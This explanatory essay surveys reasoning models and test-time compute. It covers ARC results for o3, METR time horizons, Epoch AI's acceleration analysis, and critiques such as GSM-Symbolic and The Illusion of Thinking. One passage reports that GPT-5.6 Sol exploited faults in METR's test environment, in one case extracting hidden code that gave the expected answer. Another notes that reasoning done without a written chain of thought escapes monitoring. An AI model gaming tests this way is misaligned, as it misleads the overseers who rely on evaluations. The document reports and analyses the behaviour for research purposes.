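In December 2024, OpenAI presented a preview of o3, the successor to o1. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs a competition based on Chollet's ARC puzzles, had tested it at two settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results for 100 puzzles that the foundation doesn't publish:

| | Cheaper setting | More expensive setting |
|---|---|---|
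| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens for all 100 puzzles | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

Dividing the tokens by the number of attempts gives about 56,000 per attempt at both settings, so the more expensive setting used its extra compute to make more attempts rather than longer ones. It used about 172 times as much compute and scored 12 points higher. By comparison, ARC Prize could pay a person roughly $5 to solve a puzzle.

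The dollar figures are estimates because OpenAI had not set a price for the preview. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, gave $6,677 for the cheaper setting on 400 public puzzles. ARC Prize now lists $66,772 for that run, after changing its assumed price. The ratio of compute between the settings is more reliable than either dollar figure.

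GPT-4o had scored 5% on these puzzles, so most of the improvement came at the lower-compute setting. ARC Prize wrote that nobody could have got such results by giving GPT-4 more compute. That is probably true at any practical cost, although Brown and colleagues cite earlier work by Ryan Greenblatt in which repeated sampling steadily raised a language model's score on ARC. OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training for comparison. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version from the one ARC Prize tested.

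### Controls for the amount of thinking

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) devised a simple way to control the length of a single chain of reasoning. They made their model stop by inserting the marker that ends its reasoning, and made it continue by blocking that marker and adding the word "Wait". In one example, the model would have stopped after counting two *r*s in "raspberry", but after "Wait" it counted again and found three.

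Adding "Wait" raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 56.7%, a gain of only two problems out of 30. The gain levelled off after about six additions, and blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. Stating a token limit in the prompt worked badly because the model couldn't count its own tokens. When given a limit on the number of steps instead, it wrote fewer but longer steps.

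*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning effort in current commercial models as adjustable from none to high. The study had six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, shop in a simulated grocery store at two effort settings. With high effort, the models were less likely on average to accept a product that the store had selected by default, but they were more susceptible to social influence and no harder to persuade overall.

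How much accuracy a user gets for more effort varies greatly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, discusses a graph from OpenAI's announcement of o1. In that graph, about 100 times more inference compute raised the AIME score from around 20% to around 80%. The other results can be put on the same scale:

| System and test | Increase in compute | Change in score | Points per doubling |
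|---|---|---|---|
| o1, AIME | 100-fold | 20% to 80% | 9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, SWE-bench Lite | 250-fold | 15.9% to 56% | 5 |
| o3 preview, ARC | 172-fold | 75.7% to 87.5% | 1.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH, without a perfect checker | 100-fold | 40.5% to 41.4% | 0.1 |

The table doesn't rank the systems, because the tests differ and a system that already scores 76% has less room to improve. Even if every doubling of computation raises the score by the same amount, each increase takes twice as much added computation as the one before.

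### When longer thinking makes answers worse

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In the simplest task, each prompt states that you have an apple and an orange, includes up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and ends with a question about how many fruits you have. The correct answer is always 2.

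The researchers compared short and long reasoning in two ways. They asked the model for different amounts of thinking, and they also let it choose how long to think, then ranked five answers to the same question by length. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% with longer reasoning in both comparisons. In its reasoning, it often considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant numbers. With five distractions, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70% to 30%, but only when it chose the length itself.

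R1's result doesn't prove that the extra thinking caused the harm. Muennighoff and colleagues had found that their model's shorter chains were more often right, and they suggested that a chain grows long when the model starts badly and has to backtrack. If so, length is partly a result of the model's difficulties. On logic puzzles, OpenAI's o3-mini did better when Gema and colleagues requested more reasoning, but when they left the length to the model, its longer answers were worse. The fall in Claude's score when the researchers requested more thinking is therefore better evidence that extra thinking can do harm.

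Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose the problem, and longer reasoning did not hurt performance on four standard arithmetic benchmarks. We can't infer from their results how often users will encounter the problem. But real prompts often include irrelevant documents, so users can't assume that the highest reasoning setting is the safest.

### Whether the cost will last

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that paying for more thinking with every answer will become a serious burden. In OpenAI's graphs for o1, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the AIME score only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain from 100 times more inference compute. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more training. The web version, *How well does RL scale*, finds a similar rate in a later OpenAI graph, where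 10,000 times more training raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

Ord points out that such increases were possible because reinforcement learning started from a very low base. He expects them to become impractical soon, so that most further gains from this method will require models to write many times more tokens for each task.

Epoch AI agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs productive, but doubts that the resulting costs will last. It estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold each year. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million at its low effort setting. Because each token cost more, the total cost fell only about threefold in those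 eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

Epoch also considers the 10,000-fold figure uncertain because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its o1 graphs, which show only a few points, and because newer training methods may well be more efficient. Epoch acknowledges a weakness in its own estimate too. Small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do especially well on benchmarks, so the cost of real work may be falling more slowly than the estimate suggests.

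Much of the disagreement comes from asking about different dates. If a task costs $50,000 when a model first manages it, a tenfold yearly fall would reduce the price to $500 after two years, and a fivefold yearly fall would reduce it to $2,000. But a firm that needs the task done immediately still has to pay $50,000. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also find, in *The Price of Progress*, that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks depended on more expensive models, while the price of any given score fell quickly.

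Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that the longest tasks the best models can complete in half of their attempts cost roughly 3% of what a person would charge. That share has not risen as the tasks have become longer. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, the organisation warns against treating all growth in compute as a rising price for the same work. Since half of the attempts fail, each success would cost about 6% of the human price, plus the cost of finding the failures. On these estimates, the cost of deliberation is not yet the main obstacle to handing such tasks to models.

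### Answers without written steps

Models have also become better at answering immediately. In Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, Ryan Greenblatt gave models easy mathematics problems and allowed no written reasoning. He then estimated how long a person would need for problems that a model solves 50% of the time. According to Epoch AI, this kind of ability appears to be growing exponentially. The human times are Claude Opus 4.5's estimates for a typical AIME participant, so the trend is more trustworthy than any particular number of minutes.

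A successor study, Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, extends the method to 43 benchmarks in several fields and to models as recent as GPT-5.5. The study is mainly about safety, because developers can't monitor reasoning that a model never writes down.

Epoch suggests that problems which once needed long chains of thought may now need far fewer tokens, and that reinforcement learning does not seem to have caused this. If so, language models differ from AlphaGo Zero, whose fast network improved by learning from slow search. Comparing an old model without reasoning to a new one with it would also overstate what deliberation contributed, because part of the gain would remain if the new model answered at once.

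### Whether training had to come first

More deliberation did little for earlier language models, which is odd if deliberation is simply a quantity. One reply is that long chains of reasoning became productive only after a separate training step, so models did gain a new faculty. The s1 experiment supports this. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct originally solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems. After fine-tuning on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's reasoning models, it solved 15, and forcing it to think longer added only two more. Voting among up to 64 of the original model's answers did not match the fine-tuned model's score.

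Other experiments also suggest that models need suitable training to benefit from more reasoning. Snell and colleagues had to fine-tune their model before it could usefully revise its answers, because prompting alone was largely ineffective. Zhang and colleagues found that making an untrained base model write "Wait" lowered its score. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that longer reasoning made an untrained audio model's accuracy collapse, and that it still brought no clear benefit after standard reinforcement learning. Longer reasoning helped after training that also rewarded the reasoning process, though accuracy peaked at only about 35 to 40 tokens.

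Repeated attempts could improve results even without reasoning training. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 wasn't a reasoning model, yet its score on software problems with solutions that a program could check more than tripled when it was given 250 attempts at each problem instead of one. Reasoning training mainly made longer chains of thought more useful.

That change was fairly gradual. R1-Zero improved over thousands of training steps, and OpenAI's graphs also show scores rising with the amount of reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning s1 took only 26 minutes, but s1 copied reasoning from a model that Google had already trained. Customers never used most of the intermediate versions, so the improvement looked sudden to them when OpenAI released the result.

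## 2024–2026: whether benchmark progress jumped

The arrival of reasoning models could appear on a graph of benchmark scores by release date as a one-off jump or as a steeper trend. If an index had been gaining 8 points a year, a one-off jump of 3 points would keep new models 3 points above the old trend. If the pace instead rose to 15 points a year, they would be 7 points above the old trend after one year and 14 after two. Supplying a single missing ingredient all at once should mainly produce the jump.

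### Eight curves, tested on later models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a study from April of that year, looks for such changes in four measures:

- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at about 130 and GPT-5 at about 150.
- The time horizon, from the nonprofit METR, is the length of software task that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI used its logarithm.
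- A mathematics index combines several tests, from school competitions to the much harder FrontierMath.
- WeirdML V2 is a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that models solve by writing code.

The mathematics index compares models that answered different questions, so the researchers estimated an ability θ for each model. For each question, they estimated a difficulty *b* and a number *a* for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model's chance of answering a question correctly is then 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty.

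They fitted eight curves to each measure, where *t* is time in years:

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | May jump, change slope, or both |
| Broken line | One line, or two if the data justify a break | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
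| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | Rises by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

A flexible curve can fit almost any past scores, so the researchers judged the curves by their forecasts. They fitted each curve to the data up to some date and measured how far its predictions for the next six months were from the actual scores. Then they added the next model to the data and did it again.

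The reasoning split forecast best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. The broad result held whether the researchers counted only record-setting models or all the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the study is much better evidence that progress accelerated than that the acceleration took this particular form.

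On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best forecast. The benchmark allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't concentrated on such conditions. If so, the acceleration depends partly on what developers train for and doesn't come automatically with longer reasoning. But the researchers had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so they could easily have missed a real change.

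### What reasoning training was worth in compute

In August 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the compute-equivalent gain of reasoning training, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. The method has four steps:

1. Plot the benchmark scores of a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, against the compute used to pre-train them.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve to the points.
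3. Find the reasoning model's score on the curve and read off how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach it.
4. Divide this by the training compute of the reasoning model's ordinary counterpart.

Suppose that on some benchmark each tenfold increase in compute triples the odds of a right answer, and that the ordinary model scores 50%:

| Reasoning model's score | Odds of a right answer | Compute-equivalent gain |
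|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 2.3 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 100 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 480 |

Near the top of a test, a five-point difference can change an estimate almost fivefold, which is one reason to treat such estimates as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

Epoch AI estimated a gain of about 9 from GPT-4o to o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the central estimate was around 10, with a range from 1 to 100. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more compute to train than their counterparts, so the gains were very large relative to the extra training compute.

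Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so the researchers could separate two sources of its gain over its predecessor. The gain with extended thinking off came from training, and the further gain with it on came from thinking longer. The two contributed about equally. Because the two gains multiply, a tenfold total means a little over threefold from each. Extended thinking made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens, so Claude seems to have gained less from extra computation than Jones's Hex programs gained from extra search.

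The estimate depends on Claude 3.7 Sonnet being the older model with reasoning training added, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed. The fitted curves also count improvements from better pre-training methods as effects of extra compute, which would make the gain from reasoning look too small. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) objects more fundamentally that long reasoning is an important change but can't really be quantified as efficiency. Long reasoning may let a model do things that no feasible amount of extra pre-training would. Epoch AI partly agrees, since there isn't enough text to train an ordinary model with many orders of magnitude more compute.

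On about 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection, reasoning models scored essentially no higher on average than their ordinary counterparts. On most of the others, they scored more than five percentage points higher. Scores barely rose on GeoBench, where a model guesses where someone took a photograph, and on a test of creative fiction. Fiction is harder to train for because a program can't easily grade it, and the difficulty in GeoBench may be seeing rather than reasoning. But these explanations don't cover every case, since reasoning models did better on another test with images, and o1 and o3-mini beat GPT-4.5, a larger model known for its writing, on a test of open-ended creative answers. The 10% figure probably understates the share of tasks that reasoning doesn't improve, because people who build benchmarks prefer questions with answers they can check.

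### The length of tasks a model can complete

METR's time horizon comes from tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running record of the results, explains the procedure. Skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, do most of the tasks against the clock, and the average of their successful times measures each task's difficulty. A model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve, which one can write as

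P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 40 minutes and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 10-minute task and a 20% chance on one of 160 minutes. The horizon describes how hard a task the model can do, and the model itself usually finishes much faster than a person.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists later values, from which one can work out the pace between models:

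| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | — |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

The last value is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Even if GPT-5's horizon were exactly three hours, the doubling time since then could be from about 1.3 to 8 months. Lee warns that the latest acceleration may therefore be a statistical artefact. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long people would need for them. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its graph in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with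 its current tasks.

Cheating also made time horizons harder to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited faults in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one case it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from a small, biased sample. These are serious objections to reading "12 hours" as 12 hours of a programmer's real work. They matter less for detecting a change of pace, because METR measures every model against the same human times. METR (2026) also re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals.

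### What else changed in 2024

Epoch AI points out that larger inference budgets, heavier reinforcement learning and written reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, so its labels "reasoning" and "non-reasoning" reflect all three changes together. Developers were also paying experts to write training data and using strong models to generate more of it. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Marcus attributes much of the more recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and programs that check a model's work.

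In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the ECI's best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. That change came five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, which makes it harder to credit reasoning models with all of the acceleration. Developers may already have been using more reinforcement learning on ordinary chat models, in which case part of the acceleration came before long chains of thought.

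The fitting method could also have put the break too early. In its usual version the two lines must meet, so the fit can't show a jump. Suppose the ECI jumped by 3 points in September 2024, and rose by 8 points a year before that and 15 a year after. If we extend the later line backwards, it meets the earlier one about five months before the jump, in April. So the April date is compatible with reasoning models as the cause, but also with several other explanations.

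Redwood Research's tests showed that part of the recent progress doesn't depend on written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) puts the 50% horizon of OpenAI's flagship model at roughly 15 to 40 minutes when it isn't allowed to write out any steps. An earlier study with the same tasks had forecast only that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. The tasks differ from METR's, so we can't compare this estimate directly with o1's 40 minutes.

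A later acceleration complicates the fits further. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the company's use of AI in its own research. The speed-up began around October 2025, a year after reasoning models appeared, so their introduction can't have been the direct cause. But if released models also improved faster, the trend line for reasoning models in a study like Epoch AI's would be steeper.

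Outsiders can't check the finding properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the finding in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but concedes that the public models alone could show a single step at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

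### A jump or a steeper slope

The evidence that progress sped up is fairly strong, at least in mathematics and programming, but the size of the speed-up is uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that METR's trend became 40% faster in October 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay based on METR's larger set of tasks, puts growth in the time horizon at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, so the horizon doubles about twice as often. The ECI shows a similar change. Naam reports that a five-point gain on it has corresponded to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80% success. By that rule, 8 points a year means a doubling every seven and a half months, and 15 points a year means one every four months.

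It is harder to establish that progress jumped with the first reasoning models. At one doubling every seven months, GPT-4's time horizon of 4 minutes would have grown to 32 by December 2024, and o1 reached 40. There may have been a small jump that this comparison misses, because METR's seven-month figure also covers some early reasoning models. But the rise to 40 minutes probably makes o1's improvement look larger than it was. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 of the tasks and found that those taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those taking two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the increase from GPT-4 to o1 was within the easier range, and the gains since then have mostly been above it.

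The evidence for a jump in benchmark progress is only moderate. Individual tests show jumps, as with o3 on the ARC puzzles, and Epoch AI's best-fitting curve includes both a jump and a steeper slope, but smooth curves without a jump forecast almost as well. The steeper slope may not last. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets, and Ord makes a similar argument. If that happens, the steeper slope will have been something like a large jump spread over two or three years.

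It is much less clear whether the acceleration extends to work that a program can't check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in areas including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer software, but the horizons were very different, and METR warned that much of the data was weaker. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

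## 2024–2026: what critics said was missing once models could reason

In September 2024, reasoning models began to pass tests that critics had used to argue that language models could not deliberate. The critics then named other gaps. Whether they were restating the same theory or moving the goalposts depends on whether they stated the new criterion before anyone knew how the models would do on it, and whether it follows from the theory behind the old one. A criterion can be fair by this standard even if models later meet it and prove the critic wrong.

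### Stacking blocks with o1

Kambhampati's group gave o1-preview the block-stacking problems that GPT-4 had mostly failed. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* gives the results:

| Problems | Best earlier model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Mystery, misleading words | Under 5% | 52.8% |
| Mystery, random strings | About 0% | 37.3% |
| Blocksworld, 6 to 20 blocks | Not reported | 23.6% |

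When problems used misleading words, earlier models lost nearly all of their successes, but o1-preview lost only about half. GPT-4 had solved only 10% of the Mystery problems even when the prompt explained how to translate them back into ordinary Blocksworld. The researchers called o1 an "approximate reasoner" and wrote that OpenAI was trying to add System 2-like abilities to a language model. This was a concession, because the group had previously described language models as an external System 1.

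The researchers also found that o1-preview solved fewer problems when the plans were longer, and most of the longer problems it did solve needed fewer than 28 steps. They then altered 100 small problems so that no plan could reach the goal. The model correctly identified 27 as impossible, gave an empty plan without explanation for 19, and wrote a full but useless plan for the other 54. When random strings replaced the ordinary words in the problems, it also declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

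Running a hundred problems cost about $42 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4, while the conventional planner Fast Downward solved them all almost for free and guaranteed that its plans were correct. In a longer paper, *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) put o1 in a loop with a program that checks each plan. The combined system solved more problems than o1 alone and returned only correct plans.

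People can't guarantee that their plans are correct either, so the lack of a guarantee is no evidence that o1 could not reason. It is still a good practical objection wherever a wrong plan would have serious consequences, and the group had recommended plan checkers well before o1. The scores are from a preview model that is now two years old.

Kambhampati's group also objects to treating a model's written steps as thought. Even if a model solved every Blocksworld problem, this dispute would remain, because it is about what a chain of thought represents.

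### Five smaller kiwis

The primary-school math problems in GSM8K had been public since 2021, so models might have seen the answers in training. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, turned 100 of the problems into templates and used a program to generate 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They also made some versions harder by adding clauses.

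In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. The hardest version adds a drop to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10. The same call then costs $6 + $7.50 + $10.50 = $24 before the discount and $18 after it.

A last set of problems included a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

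| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The evidence that changing names and numbers lowers scores is weak. A score near 95% on 100 questions has a standard error of about two points, so o1-preview's drop of 3.3 points could be chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are not significant under the statistical assumptions of their critics, Ivanova and co-authors. The extra clauses hurt small models badly but hardly affected o1-preview, the opposite of what we would expect if it were only matching familiar problems.

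The irrelevant clause lowered accuracy much more, by too much to be chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues think the models turn statements into operations without understanding them. The models may instead have learned, as many schoolchildren do, to treat every number in a word problem as relevant. The researchers report no scores for people, and a few of their questions are ambiguous. One asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reader might reasonably leave out the donated ones. Still, the critics were right about this weakness, and it outlasted o1. In 2025, Gema and colleagues found that irrelevant statements lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4, a much later reasoning model.

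### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025, four of the researchers who had rewritten the GSM8K problems, with two colleagues at Apple, published the best-known criticism of reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make harder one piece at a time:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
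- In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue pieces in a row change places by sliding or jumping forward, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, *n* actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present.
- Blocks World is the block-stacking problem again.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek's R1 with its ordinary counterpart V3, using 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models were clearly ahead. On large ones, every model's accuracy fell to around zero. Close to that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were mostly well below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did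 not help.

The collapse looks like evidence of some basic limit, but small errors alone can produce one. If a model gets each move right independently with the same probability, its chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi is:

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so even a constant error rate would make the share of puzzles solved fall steeply, but that doesn't fully explain these results. Claude solved five disks almost every time, which suggests an accuracy of about 99.9% per move. At that rate it should have solved eight disks three times in four, but the solutions in its reasoning were almost always wrong from eight disks upwards. It also made its first error before move 50 with twelve disks, but only after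 about 100 moves with ten. So its accuracy per move seems to have fallen as the puzzle grew.

### The replies and the re-tests

Lawsen (2025) raised two main objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that he says the AI model Claude Opus mostly wrote. The first was that the Tower of Hanoi tested how much text a model would write. One model's output had stopped partway, with a note that this was to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran too few trials to give a firm figure.

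Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move, which leaves room for about 12 disks within the 64,000-token limit, and he acknowledges that most models failed before nine. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues add that with eight disks the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255. Stopping early would not explain that error. The short program is also weak evidence of reasoning, because the standard solution is in many textbooks and probably in the training data.

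Lawsen's second objection was decisive. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving impossible problems. They removed these cases, along with towers of more than 12 disks, but replied that models mostly failed even with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on both puzzles. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each prompt from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of the answer was not the whole problem. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth without finishing.

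On River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini reliably solved problems with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four. It also had little trouble with a boat for two, the setting in which Claude had failed with three pairs. The hard cases were four or five pairs with a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of how hard the puzzle is, and these results contradict the claim that reasoning models can't solve even small River Crossing problems.

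*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) still found similar collapses on nine puzzles, with models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The paper deserves some caution because it lists parameter counts for models whose developers keep those counts secret. It also takes abrupt failure as a sign of pattern matching, but the table of disks above shows that this is a poor inference.

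*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) provides better evidence. It tests models on a hidden formula with many terms, which outputs 1 if an odd number of them are true. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 new rows of data, and has to name the next term, which guessing gets right once in 220 attempts. To find it, the model must work out and cancel what the known terms contribute to each row, so the calculation gets longer as the list of terms grows.

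| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Sol, running code | Opus, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Written reasoning alone evidently still has a limit, even in strong models with high reasoning effort, but on this task the limit hardly affects a model that can run code. Running the code seems to matter more than having thought of it. In a further experiment, two small models that still had a successful program in context but could no longer execute anything did no better than chance on the next term.

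Shojaee and colleagues deliberately ruled out tools. They compare a model that uses them to a student who wants software to do the integrals in a mathematics exam, when the teacher already has the answers and wants to find out what the student understands. The rule makes sense for studying what a network can do by itself, but an employer has no reason to adopt it. The last two columns matter more for how useful a model is in deployment, but only for work that a program can do.

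### From right answers to proofs

By early 2025, reasoning models did well on the AIME, where each answer is a single number. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested 11 of the best models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs, and most scored close to zero. Testing proofs was reasonable because training had rewarded right answers regardless of the reasoning behind them.

The result was out of date within four months. In July 2025, according to a reference in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini had officially reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which also requires proofs. The two competitions set different problems and DeepMind used a newer system, so we can't tell which change explains the better result. *Proof or Bluff?* correctly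 described the limits of "current" models at the time, but anyone who took those as lasting limits of reasoning models was wrong.

### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

The same thing happened more than once with Chollet's puzzles. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on that year's competition, says that entrants raised the best score from 33% to 55.5%. It concludes that "new ideas are still needed" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the unclaimed grand prize was strong evidence that nobody had a solution yet. In the month the report came out, OpenAI's preview of o3 scored 75.7% at its cheaper setting.

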